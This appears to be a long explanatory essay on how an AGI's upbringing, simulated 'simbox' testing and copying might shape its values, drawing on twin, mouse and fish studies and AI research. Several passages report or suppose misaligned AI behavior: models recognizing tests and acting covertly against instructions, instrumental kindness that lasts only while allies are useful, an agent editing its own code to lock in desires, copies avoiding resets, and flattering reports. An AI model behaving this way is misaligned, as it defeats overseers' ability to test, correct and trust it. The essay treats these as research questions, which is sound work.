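Parents seem to have more influence on religion, at least for a while. Laura Koenig and colleagues (2005) asked 273 pairs of adult male twins how religious they were and how religious they had been when growing up. The shared home accounted for 56% of the variation in childhood but only 18% in adulthood, while the share for genes rose from 12% to 44%. The childhood figures rely on the men's memories, but the result resembles something Byrnes expects of an AGI. He argues that parents can often shape a child's behavior at home, but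 that grown children who move to a distant city settle into whatever suits them there.

### What neglect and warmth can change

Low estimates of the shared home's effect apply to the homes studied, few of which were terrible. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project studied children whose early lives were much worse. Starting in 2001, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox, Charles Zeanah and their colleagues randomly assigned 136 young children in Romanian institutions to foster care or to the usual care, which at first meant staying in the institution for most children in that group. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups are good evidence of what family care does.

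At four and a half, the foster children had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for the usual-care group and 109 for local children who had never lived in an institution. When the children were about 12, Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues (2015) measured callousness, a trait closer to values, and found more of it among those who had lived in institutions than among those who had not. Boys assigned to foster care were less callous than boys assigned to usual care, but there was no such difference among girls. Early neglect can evidently do lasting harm that a good family only partly repairs.

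Ordinary warmth may matter too, especially for children at genetic risk. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) followed 561 families who had adopted a child soon after birth. Children whose birth mothers had a history of severe antisocial behavior showed more callous behavior at 27 months, even though they had little or no contact with those mothers. The link was weaker when the adoptive mother gave plenty of praise and encouragement at 18 months. The study was observational, so easygoing toddlers may have attracted more praise. The children were also very young, so the study can't show how they will treat people as adults.

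These findings are compatible, because the contribution of genes or homes depends on how much each varies in the group. All the twins had human genes, and most had adequate homes. A brain-like AGI could differ from humans far more than one child differs from another, both in its innate drives and in its childhood, so the human numbers could understate how much both matter. The findings still support Byrnes's plan, in which developers get the drives right first, because even the warmest adoptive mothers in Hyde's study were raising children who had human social instincts.

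It is less clear how long the effects of an AGI's childhood would last. Byrnes starts from the view that developers should "mostly forget about the childhood environment", since the AGI will keep learning from the real world. The temporal-difference rule supports this view for any single value, because enough new experience outweighs the value's initial level.

But this assumes that the AGI has those experiences. The assistant that never tried flattery, for example, stayed candid. A childhood could similarly have lasting effects by determining what an AGI seeks out and avoids. Byrnes adds that an AGI might take irreversible actions, or edit its own code to lock in its early desires, before the real world had time to change those desires.

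### How an AGI's childhood would differ from a child's

Speed is the most practical difference. Byrnes considers it possible that a brain-like AGI would run a thousand times faster than a human brain, though he says the figure could be much lower or higher. At a thousand times human speed, it would get through twenty years of experience in about a week. But 5,000 hours of live conversation with one person, as part of its upbringing, would take 208 days even if the person never slept. During a ten-second pause in the conversation, the AGI could do thinking that would take a human nearly three hours. A company that insisted on live conversation might lose to one that had convinced itself video was enough.

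Children also spend years among stronger people who can catch them misbehaving, whereas an AGI might quickly become more powerful than the people raising it. Byrnes has gone back and forth on whether an AGI would still behave well in that position. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, which suggests that a being nobody could catch would have no reason to be honest. But he dislikes the thought of getting caught even in a lie that the other person wouldn't mind, and he hardly minds annoying people when he is confident that he is right. He concludes that his honesty depends mostly on pride, and that such pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power if the motivation is set up correctly. His evidence is his own introspection, and he has never had anything like an AGI's power.

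An AGI may have no body and no peers. Turing joked that his child machine could not fetch the coal and that other children would make too much fun of it at school. He didn't think either problem was serious, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, showed that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate somehow. But Keller had a human brain, a body and a family. Children also learn to share and to make up after quarrels by dealing with others about as strong as they are. An AGI may have no such equals unless its developers provide them, perhaps in a simulated world.

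The difference that most favors the developers is that they can start again. They can save a snapshot before a risky lesson and go back to it if the lesson turns out badly, or try a hundred different childhoods. But this helps only to the extent that they can recognize a good result. Suppose one upbringing in ten produces good values, and the developers' test passes every good system and a tenth of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 good systems and 90 bad ones would pass. Developers who repeated the process until a system passed would therefore end up with a bad one almost half the time. Byrnes also expects brain-like AGIs to be conscious, which would make discarding the failures a moral question.

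### How language models get their character

Today's language models can imitate many kinds of speakers, and according to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), post-training makes them good at playing one character, the helpful assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal directions corresponding to character traits appear very early in pre-training and can still steer the finished model. Post-training therefore seems to build on traits the model can already represent, whereas Byrnes wants an AGI's character to grow out of its innate rewards.

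Developers often write down the character they want in a document called a constitution. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recommends describing who the model is, as in "I am risk-averse", rather than listing what it should do in each situation. This is a little like the pride in one's self-image that Byrnes hopes for, but a model could predict what a proud, honest character would write without having any motive resembling pride.

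In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped propose model raising, tested whether it helps to start early. They added short first-person moral reflections to about 10% of the documents in a pre-training dataset. One model trained on the reflections throughout pre-training and another only near the end, and both then had the same further training. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in that further training, the first model chose the risky option less often than the second. The gap was about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion weights and 19 points for models with 3 billion, which also trained on five times as much text.

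At the smaller size, reflections written in the third person barely improved how well models followed the constitution, which supports the emphasis on an "I". But starting early was no better than starting late at making models refuse harmful requests, and its advantage in moral dilemmas depended on later training that matched the character in the reflections. Because models this small often hedge or refuse to answer, the researchers judged their choices by the probability the models gave each option. The results therefore show which written answers the models preferred, not how they would act.

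The researchers then trained the finished models on 60,000 examples from chemistry education. All of them made worse choices in the moral dilemmas, though those with an early start still did better than the rest. On one set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and an early start gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought that share back to about 2% and restored most of the lost performance on the dilemmas.

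## Growing up in a simulation, and whether the values carry over

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell, a startup founder who blogs about AI and neuroscience, proposes raising brain-like agents in societies of their equals inside a simbox, a sealed simulated world. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". Developers would watch how the agents treated one another and release only those that turned out well.

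### How the agents would learn to care

Cannell thinks the brain is a general learning machine whose adult form depends mostly on its surroundings. If so, developers can best control an agent by choosing what it experiences.

A newborn agent needs some reason to act before it understands anyone else. Cannell would give it curiosity and a drive for empowerment, which roughly means keeping many options open. The usual formal measure is

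$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here $I(A;S')$ is the mutual information between the agent's actions $A$ and the situation $S'$ that follows, which measures how much the agent's choices determine what happens next. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions from situation $s$. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of situations the agent can bring about. A prisoner who can't leave her cell has 0 bits, and one who can reach any of eight rooms has 3. Cannell thinks AGI probably needs some drive of this kind, and that such a drive is obviously dangerous.

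To succeed in a society, the agent has to predict its companions, so it will learn what they want. Making it care about what they want is harder, because programmers can't know in advance which of its billions of connections will come to represent those wishes, and so can't connect them to its motivation. Cannell thinks evolution solved this with "correlation-guided proxy matching". A crude innate circuit responds to roughly the same things as a concept the brain will learn later, and because the two are active together, the brain can find the learned concept and attach a drive to it. His example is sexual attraction, which might start from simple detectors for human shapes and symmetry. Engineers could take a shortcut by raising a first generation of agents, finding the circuits that represent other agents' goals, and building trimmed copies of those circuits into the next generation.

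Over its childhood, the agent would then shift from empowering itself to empowering others, and Cannell expects the timing to be tricky. He aims at other people's empowerment rather than their specific goals because those goals may not survive great changes in ability, while nearly every goal requires options. This target would suit a lifelong learner, but people don't always want more options. Cannell points out that an agent driven purely by empowerment would rarely raise children, so an AI that maximized people's empowerment might discourage them from having any.

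Byrnes likes the matching idea but doubts that the underlying drives are so simple. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, he argues that humans have many separate innate drives, such as a fear of heights, which only approximate a drive for empowerment. Such approximations tend to fail in new environments. Cannell replies that children learn even the desire for status, because they discover early that what their parents think greatly affects their lives.

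### The final exam

The simplest simbox would be a text adventure run by a language model. Later ones might resemble Minecraft, and eventually a fully realistic world. These worlds would usually have magic in place of technology. Agents would have practical reasons to study magic, so developers could see how inventive the agents were. Magic could also provide equivalents of nuclear weapons and resurrection.

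In Cannell's most demanding test, one agent gains supreme power and must choose what to do with it. It can bring all the other agents back to life and empower them permanently by giving up its own life, or it can keep power forever to their detriment. Human judges would score such choices and could inspect the agents' thoughts. The agents would never receive the scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges. Cannell would also copy the other agents, including those who had died, out of several finished worlds and ask them which world they would want to be revived in.

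None of this works if the agents know they are being tested, since an agent that expects a reward for kindness has a selfish reason to be kind. Cannell therefore wants the agents to know nothing about computers or simulations. He also worries that belief in a god who rewards altruism would spoil the test in the same way. His worlds would need carefully written philosophies with no such god, which he considers harder than preventing escapes. He argues that a genius born in a village in 400 BCE might at best become a Plato, and more likely a farmer, so a brilliant agent without modern knowledge would pose almost no danger.

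### Evolving social instincts

Developers could let simulated evolution find a mechanism for altruism instead of designing one. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* describes a simple form of simulated evolution, in which agents with small neural networks gather food on a grid and change only by mutation. A society of agents that needed one another might evolve compassion.

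Byrnes suspects that this hope is part of the motivation for projects like DeepMind's Melting Pot, which Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2021. Melting Pot is a set of tests in which agents learn together in a small game world and then have to cope with unfamiliar companions. In one game, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and nobody can pick apples while cleaning. The tests measure whether agents cooperate, which they might do out of self-interest.

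Byrnes objects to evolving instincts this way. Evolution gave humans spite and jealousy as well as compassion, so even an exact copy of the human result would be flawed. He also doubts that a simulated society would produce anything so human. If it did, the agents would have kind instincts toward the other AIs in the simulation, but not necessarily toward people. He adds that every design the search can reach might produce a callous agent, and then a longer search would not help. He would rather have programmers write the steering subsystem themselves, so that they can see what it does.

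*The Selfish Machine* gives a reason for more optimism. It argues that people choose which AIs survive, as they do with domestic animals, and can favor docile, unaggressive ones. Selfish traits become a serious danger if AIs "go feral" and reproduce without supervision. Developers running a simbox would act as breeders, but they could select only for traits they can observe.

### Releasing a design or an individual

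Developers could release either a design, meaning the reward function and learning rules, or an individual agent with the values it has learned. The simbox lets them observe the values a design produces in simulation. If they release the design and raise a new agent in the real world, nobody has observed what values the design produces there. If they release an individual agent, it starts with the values they observed and then goes on learning.

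Cannell mainly wants to judge designs. He says a simbox would ideally require one extra training run, outside the box, after all the runs inside it. But he would also let some individuals out if the benefits clearly outweighed the risks.

Developers need evidence from many separate lives before they can trust a design, since one well-behaved agent may have been lucky. The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies* discusses an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes with language models that are now old. In each society, agents decided how much to give one another, and the most successful agents passed their strategies to the next generation. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative than societies of GPT-4o, but results also varied between runs of the same model. The weights never changed, so all the variation between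 those runs came from chance and from what the agents told one another.

Suppose 300 agents grow up independently and none betrays the others. If the true rate of betrayal were $p$, the chance of seeing none would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 1%. Developers could be fairly confident that the rate was below 1% in worlds like those. But Cannell expects memory to be so scarce that a cluster could run hundreds of agents only if they shared most of their minds. If the 300 agents were 100 copies each of 3 minds, and the copies always made the same choice, the same result would rule out only rates above 63%. The final exam takes even more computation, because each world produces one winner.

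To trust an individual agent, developers would instead test it in many situations and see how its values responded to new experience, giving much less weight to how its siblings turned out. The agent's main difficulty would be arriving in a strange world. Cannell says that an agent raised in a cartoon would have no more reason to accept our world as real than we would have to accept one with four spatial dimensions. He means this as reassurance about escapes, but for the same reason, a released agent might not recognize humans as the kind of being it cares about. Innate detectors could also fail in the new world. Byrnes notes that the human brainstem's face detector seems to respond to three dark blobs in a rough triangle, and a detector that crude might work on simulated faces and fail on real ones.

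In an online exchange, a critic who strongly favored sandbox tests told Cannell that such tests couldn't establish safety, because code that grew into a good agent in the sandbox might grow into a dangerous one outside. Cannell answered that developers should vary the simulated worlds widely. He argued that intelligence and altruism don't depend on the details of physics, and that agents that had learned to serve many kinds of companion would learn to serve humans too. The critic also asked whether the simbox would contain real people. Without them, the agents would first meet humans after release, but including them would mean someone had to make the contact safe. Cannell thought people might take part early on but would not be essential later.

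### What robotics suggests

Robot engineers have long known that skills learned in simulation can fail in reality, because simulated friction, weight and camera images are never quite right. A common remedy is domain randomization, which varies these properties so widely that the real world looks like one more variation. In 2019, OpenAI trained the controller of a robot hand entirely in simulation, widening the variations as the controller improved. The real hand then solved a Rubik's Cube about 60% of the time, but only 20% from the hardest scrambles.

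Cannell's plan to vary an agent's companions applies domain randomization to people. It could well help, but it covers only the kinds of variation that somebody thought to include.

Engineers also correct their simulators with real data. Tairan He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot in simulation, recorded where its real movements differed, used the differences to make the simulation more accurate, and then continued training in it. For values, the equivalent would be to release an agent, see what it does wrong and improve the simbox. But while engineers can see a robot fall over, an agent with bad values might behave well for years, and the first clear evidence might come when it is too powerful to stop.

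*Blog post review* (2022), a response to Cannell's essay, says with fair confidence that toy worlds can be rich enough to train human-level AGI. The biggest problem it raises is that developers may not have enough computing power for a world realistic enough to test values. It also argues that realism conflicts with containment, since a more realistic world teaches an agent more about ours. Cannell replied that he didn't see why testing values should need more realism than testing intelligence. One reason it would is that an agent with a gap in its values can appear to succeed until circumstances change, while a gap in its abilities usually makes it fail.

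### Goals that match only in the simulation

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues used a video game called CoinRun to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged monsters and jumped over pits, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

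In a simbox, treating others well and keeping useful allies would usually go together, much as the coin and the end of the level did. An agent could learn to care only about keeping useful allies, and it would look kind until it no longer needed any. Cannell's final exam separates the two, as moving the coin did, by giving the agent so much power that allies are useless to it.

Rohin Shah and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it was losing reward. In another example, an agent that never stopped training earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. The agent did no harm while it was clumsy, but as it improved, it cut down nearly the whole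 forest, and only much later did it learn to leave enough trees standing. The agent's own progress had put it in a new situation, and it recovered only because the trees could grow back.

More recent work suggests that random variation may not be enough. Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025) compared it with training that concentrates on situations of high regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's score:

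$$\text{regret}(\pi, E) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', E) - V(\pi, E)$$

Here $V(\pi,E)$ is the score that behavior $\pi$ earns in environment $E$. Suppose an agent pursuing the wrong goal earns a perfect score of 1 in 999 levels out of 1,000 and 0 in the last. Its average is 0.999, so ordinary training has almost nothing to correct, but its regret in the last level is 1. In grid worlds, agents trained to reduce their worst regret were less likely to learn the wrong goal, though the available methods didn't always succeed.

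Cannell's developers could look for high-regret worlds when they compared designs. They would still need to include a situation that reveals a design's flaws among the possible worlds, and recognize the right choice in it. If they kept retrying until a design passed, some bad designs would get through, as with repeated childhoods, so they would have to keep some worlds in reserve.

### Powers that only an AI has

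Some of the most important situations are hard to simulate. Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* gives the example of a demigod, Ev, who couldn't include video games in her early tests of her humans. An AGI in the real world could copy itself, run faster or edit its reward function. A simulation can't test whether an agent would be tempted to do these things if the agent doesn't know it is software.

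Magic could provide substitutes, such as a duplication spell or a potion that changes what the drinker wants. A well-designed agent might treat the potion and the code edit alike, but that is a guess about how it would generalize. Cannell replies to such concerns in part by arguing that a simbox needn't reproduce every threat, because an agent that really cares about others will handle threats nobody simulated. This is true of an agent that cares about others, but developers are running the tests to find out whether theirs does.

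### Recognizing the simulation

Unlike Cannell's sheltered villagers, today's language models have read about computers, simulations and AI safety tests. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts drawn from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

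A model's ability to recognize tests can change its behavior. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning also referred more often to the possibility that it was in a test. When the researchers removed these references, covert actions became more common, so some of the improvement probably came from the model recognizing that it might be in a test. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. Suppressing the internal activity associated with such suspicions made the model misbehave somewhat more in some tests.

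Suppression might also make tests more reliable. Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it thought it was being evaluated. They could then make it act as though it was in real use, even when the prompt suggested a test, by adjusting its internal activity. Developers could try this in a simbox, but they would have to know what to look for, since an agent with no concept of a simulation might instead come to believe, for example, that its ancestors were watching.

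Keeping modern knowledge from agents remains the more thorough solution, but developers then couldn't start from a language model trained on the internet, and an agent raised in a world of magic would have to be taught again before it could do useful work. Commenters also doubt that agents would stay ignorant. An agent might infer something from its own internal structure, though one commenter thought it unlikely that the agent could then sabotage the experiment or persuade its keepers to release it.

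A released individual would certainly learn that its whole childhood had been an experiment, and might reasonably suspect that the real world was another. One commenter proposed using this suspicion as a safeguard, with an AI that always thinks it is in a simulation. Suppose a selfish agent gains 1 by seizing power in the real world and loses 1 if it tries in a simulation. It will hold back as long as it thinks the chance of being in a simulation is above one half. But this protection would disappear if the agent found good evidence that it was in the real world, and a lifelong learner would have years to look for it.

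### Generated worlds

When Cannell wrote, building a rich simulated world took a large team of artists and programmers. He predicted that language models would help write the worlds and that simulators would turn the text into everything from cities to blades of grass. Part of this has happened. In August 2025, Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, which turns a written description into a world that users can explore in real time. Later that year the company showed an agent, SIMA 2, working in worlds that Genie 3 had generated. Dreamer 4, from Danijar Hafner and colleagues (2025), practiced Minecraft entirely inside a learned model of the game and then sometimes found diamonds in the real game, a task that takes thousands of steps.

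Generated worlds make variety much easier to produce, which helps with both domain randomization and the search for revealing situations. They are less suited to raising a society. At its launch, Genie 3 could keep a world consistent for only a few minutes, and DeepMind listed interactions among several independent agents as an unsolved problem. Such models also learn from modern video, so a car or a computer screen might appear in a world meant to have neither. And an agent could learn to exploit errors in the generated physics or the generated people. If it learned kindness from characters who always forgave it, it might not stay kind to someone who didn't.

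### What developers would owe the agents

If the agents are conscious, as Byrnes expects brain-like AGIs to be, developers running a simbox would be creating people in order to deceive them, and might let some of them destroy the rest. Cannell takes the problem seriously but thinks the danger of a selfish AGI taking over currently matters more. He suggests that developers might avoid or fake some of the agents' suffering, and could save every agent of moral worth so that a later civilization could revive it. He estimated in 2022 that storing an agent would cost about $100 a year.

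Storing the agents would make death in the simbox less final, but they wouldn't know that, so they would still fear it and grieve for one another. Faking the suffering could undermine the experiment. If an agent learns compassion partly from its own pain, a painless childhood might leave it unable to understand the suffering it could cause people.

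## Copies of one system that learn separately

Raising a brain-like AGI would be expensive, so developers would want to do it once and copy the result. Byrnes compares this to raising a child until she is a skilled adult, then using a science-fiction duplicating machine to make a thousand copies of her for a thousand different jobs. Each copy would need some training on the job but wouldn't have to be raised again.

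Copies of a lifelong learner, unlike copies of a frozen model, are identical only at the moment of copying.

### How copies come apart

A computer can copy every weight exactly. Two copies that received the same inputs and random numbers would make the same updates and stay identical. But in real use, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, copies have different users, tasks and tool results. A copy that gives good tax advice will probably get more tax questions.

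Differences in knowledge are mostly welcome, since copies are given different jobs so that they learn different things. Their skills can also change in less welcome ways. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a coding system that becomes good at breaking into software because it works for a security researcher, and a medical system that learns from empathetic conversations and gets worse at reasoning about patients' privacy.

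Values can change with the job too. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* mentions a 2026 experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. A copy that did such work for a year might come to value not getting caught, while a copy that catalogued fossils for a year would have no reason to. Even copies with unchanged value weights could disagree about a situation, because their world models might describe it differently.

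A simple model illustrates how far copies might drift apart, though it is not a forecast. In the model, each day's experience shifts one learned value by a random amount, typically 0.01, independently in each copy. Upward and downward shifts partly cancel, so the gap between two copies typically grows with the square root of time. After $n$ days, the gap has a standard deviation of $0.01\sqrt{2n}$, which is about 0.28 after 400 days. About a third of pairs would differ by more than that.

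Now suppose the copies share a reward function that pulls the value 5% of the way back each day toward the level it supports. If $x_t$ is a copy's distance from that level on day $t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ is the day's random shift, then

$$x_{t+1} = 0.95\,x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The standard deviation of the gap settles at $0.01\sqrt{2/(1-0.95^2)}$, or about 0.045, and changes very little after the first month.

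An operator with a thousand copies also has to worry about the most extreme one. After 400 days, the copy that had drifted furthest upward would typically be about 0.65 above where it started without the pull, and about 0.10 above with it.

The reassuring result depends on the pull drawing every copy to the same place. But one reward function can support different values in different jobs, as it can for people in different societies. If one job supports a level 0.3 higher than another, the 5% pull will move two copies apart much faster than random drift would, and the gap between them will reach 90% of that difference in about 45 days.

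Copies can also learn different behavior because they stop trying alternatives. Suppose users of the assistant approve of 70% of candid reports and 90% of flattering ones. Many copies start by assigning both kinds a value of 0. Each copy always writes the kind it values more, and chooses at random when the values are equal. Its first approved report raises the value of that kind above 0, so it writes only that kind from then on. About 44% of the copies would end up permanently candid and 56% permanently flattering, although they have the same code, the same reward function and the same sort of users. If they occasionally tried the other kind, they would all eventually come to favor flattery.

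The pull could even reverse. If a copy likes something slightly more than the other copies do, seeks it out, and comes to like it more as a result, the difference keeps growing. At 5% growth a day, a gap of 0.01 becomes 1.3 in a hundred days.

### Mice and fish with the same genes

Biologists have looked for this kind of feedback in animals that share their genes. Julia Freund and colleagues (2013) kept 40 inbred female mice for three months in one large enclosure with several levels, connecting tubes and nesting boxes. Twenty antennas tracked a tag in each mouse, according to *New neurons stand out from the crowd*, Science in the Classroom's annotated edition of their paper. The researchers used the tracks to calculate "roaming entropy", which is low when a mouse keeps to a few spots and high when it spreads its time evenly over the enclosure.

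The variance between mice rose 22-fold, but much of that increase may have arisen because the researchers added up each mouse's scores over four periods. If every mouse had kept its habits from the first period, its final total would have been four times its first score, and the variance between mice would have been 16 times as large. The stronger evidence is that a mouse's first score did not reliably predict how fast its total rose afterward. In *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, a 2023 follow-up with 38 mice, individual differences in roaming also grew from one three-week block to the next, as some mice kept exploring while others settled down.

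*Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* proposes feedback as the explanation. A mouse that explores slightly more has more varied experiences, which change its brain and so affect how it explores. This fits Freund's mice, since those that roamed more widely had also grown more new neurons in the hippocampus (a correlation of 0.46), though a correlation cannot show which came first. Only some traits became more variable in the later study.

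Each mouse in these experiments was part of the others' surroundings, so the mice did not really share one environment. In *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality*, genetically identical mice in a shared "city" gradually came to differ in how much time they spent alone, which depends partly on what the other mice do.

Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) ran a stricter test in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*. They used the Amazon molly, an all-female fish species whose young are clones of their mother and need no parental care. They isolated some fish at birth and others after 7 or 28 days in a group. When the fish were seven weeks old, the researchers measured how far each one swam in an open tank on four occasions. Stable differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variation,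 even among the fish isolated from birth. Living in a group made no detectable difference.

Differences between clones may arise partly before birth. In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) photographed 26 clones every three seconds during the day for ten weeks. The fish already differed consistently in swimming speed on their first day, and the differences gradually widened.

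In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) followed 107 cloned fish for four weeks and found less consistency at the start, though it also grew with time. Differences between mothers explained about 66% of the variation in swimming speed but only 2% of the variation in refuge use. Fish living in water that carried a predator's scent swam more slowly and stayed nearer the refuge, but they differed from one another as much as the fish in clean water did.

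Developers can copy software exactly, so differences from before birth have no equivalent in an AGI. The growth of differences later in life is more relevant, because it suggests that a learner's own behavior can enlarge very small initial differences. The predator experiment also shows that a pressure on every individual can shift the average without making individuals more alike. An operator who gave every copy the same corrective lesson might likewise shift their average behavior but leave them just as different from each other. But swimming speed and roaming are habits, and nobody measured anything resembling a moral value in these animals.

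### Identical twins

Researchers can use questionnaires to study values in human twins. *Beyond culture and the family*, a review of twin studies, reports signs of genetic influence on most values. Beam (2013) notes that the remaining differences between identical twins must come from the environment, though results from the cloned fish suggest that "environment" has to include accidents of development before birth.

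The data don't show twins becoming steadily less alike, as they would in the random model without a pull. *Age at separation, residential mobility, and depressive symptoms among twins*, a Finnish study, found that the correlation between identical twins' symptoms of depression was 0.56 at age 17 and 0.52 in young adulthood. Studies of political attitudes have not found steady divergence either.

Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, surveyed German twins aged about 15, 21 and 27. They measured the twins' support for obedience and convention, and their acceptance of some groups ranking above others. Adult twins resembled each other more than adolescent twins did. In the statistical model, the greater resemblance in attitudes to authority came from surroundings that twins share with each other but not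 with their other siblings. The study surveyed different twins at each age and measured each attitude with only four questions, so the result is weak evidence about how any one pair changes.

Genes may keep leading twins to similar friends and jobs, and twins also talk to each other. Copies of an AGI would start with far more in common than twins do, since they would share memories and learned values as well as innate drives. But an operator could give them experiences that differ much more than twins' do, and could prevent them from ever communicating.

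Twins become less alike physically in some ways over time. *Genetic, environmental and stochastic factors in monozygotic twin discordance* discusses methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that affects which genes are active. In the 2005 study that drew attention to the role of age, the youngest pair of twins had identical methylation levels.

Age also affects how long the influence of experience lasts. *Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development* (Briley and Tucker-Drob, 2014) combined 24 studies that followed 21,057 pairs of siblings. Environmental influences contributed almost nothing to the stability of personality in early childhood but a moderate amount in adulthood. One explanation is that adults settle into steady jobs and relationships, which keep having the same effect year after year. Similarly, if a copy kept one job for years, the job might keep its values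 stable but different from those of the other copies.

### Averaging the copies

An operator could try to undo the divergence by merging the copies, most simply by averaging each weight across all of them. Whether this works depends on how closely related the networks are.

A network with two weights, whose output is $y = w_2 w_1 x$, shows why. A network with weights $(1, 1)$ and a network with weights $(-1, -1)$ both compute $y = x$, but their average has weights $(0, 0)$ and always outputs 0. Suppose instead that two copies start from $(1, 1)$ and learn to output $1.2x$, one by moving to $(1.2, 1)$ and the other to $(1, 1.2)$. Their average, $(1.1, 1.1)$, outputs $1.21x$, which is nearly right. Networks that started from different weights can store the same skill in incompatible ways, but copies of one network usually still store most of what they know in the same places.

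Brendan McMahan and colleagues (2017) showed this with networks that read handwritten digits. They trained two networks on different small sets of digits, then averaged their weights. The averaged network did better than either original if both had started from the same random weights, but very badly if they had not. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues (2020) found that a shared start is not always enough. They split partly trained image networks into pairs of copies and trained the copies on the same data in different random orders. Averaging a pair worked only if the split came late enough, which for one standard network was about 20% of the way through training. If brain-like networks behave the same way, copies made after an AGI had finished its upbringing would be well past the equivalent point.

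Merging is now a practical technique for language models. Prateek Yadav and colleagues (2024) merged up to eight specialized versions of models with as many as 64 billion weights, and found that larger and better-trained models merged more easily. In 2025, Cohere built its Command A model partly by training separate models for areas such as coding and safety, then merging them.

Copies of a lifelong learner would need to be merged repeatedly. Sebastian Dziadzio and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of merging as new tasks arrive, and found that the starting point for each round of training mattered more than the formula for combining the weights.

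Merging fails most often when copies have changed the same weights in opposite directions, because the changes then cancel. Concepts that the copies formed after they separated would be especially hard to merge. Two copies might use the same units for unrelated concepts, or different units for the same concept, and averaging the weights would garble the concepts in either case.

Merging the copies reduces random drift in their values but not drift they share. In the random model, averaging a thousand copies after 400 days shrinks the typical drift from 0.2 to about 0.006, because the copies' random changes mostly cancel. But if every job also pushes the value up by 0.001 a day, the merged system will be 0.4 too high, which is also the average error of the copies. Merging therefore doesn't correct a flaw in the shared reward function. It can also weaken a skill that only one copy has learned,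 because a plain average keeps only a thousandth of that copy's weight changes.

Some merging methods try to preserve skills by giving large or consistent changes more influence, but this could also preserve a harmful change. Hasan Hammoud and colleagues (2024) found that popular methods passed on one model's poor safety behavior along with its expertise. They got better results by including safety examples when they chose how much weight to give each model.

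### Separate learning, resets and shared memory

The table compares an operator's main options, using the random model without a pull and a thousand copies.

| Policy | Typical gap between two copies | Main cost | Where one bad change ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate learning | 0.28 after 400 days | Every copy must learn every lesson itself | In one copy |
| Reset every 30 days | 0.08 just before a reset | Every copy loses a month's learning | In one copy, until the next reset |
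| Average every 30 days | 0.08 just before merging | Rare skills fade | In every copy, diluted |
| One shared memory | Close to none | Copies no longer fail independently | In every copy, at full strength |

Letting each copy learn separately is the simplest policy, but the operator would not have the resources to test a thousand different systems after every lesson. Resetting the copies makes them predictable again but erases what they have learned. If a job takes 20 days to learn, a copy that is reset every 30 days is fully competent for only a third of its working life. A copy that had come to prefer its new values might also try to avoid the reset.

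*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a compromise in which a company keeps its freely learning agent in-house and regularly releases tested snapshots, each replacing the one before. Customers would benefit from what the agent had learned, but only after a delay, and each new snapshot would lack whatever their own copies had learned.

Commercial pressure favors sharing what each copy learns, because it is wasteful for a thousand copies to make the same discovery separately. The same essay predicts that copies will share a memory bank or even weight updates. Its early example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where several agents working on one task can read the same instruction file. Sharing could also help with safety, since one correction would reach every copy.

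If copies share everything they learn, mistakes would spread as easily as useful knowledge. Suppose each of a thousand isolated copies has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of acquiring a dangerous value. On average, about one copy a year would acquire it, and the other 999 might notice. If the copies share everything they learn, there is a 63% chance that at least one acquires the value during the year and passes it to all the others.

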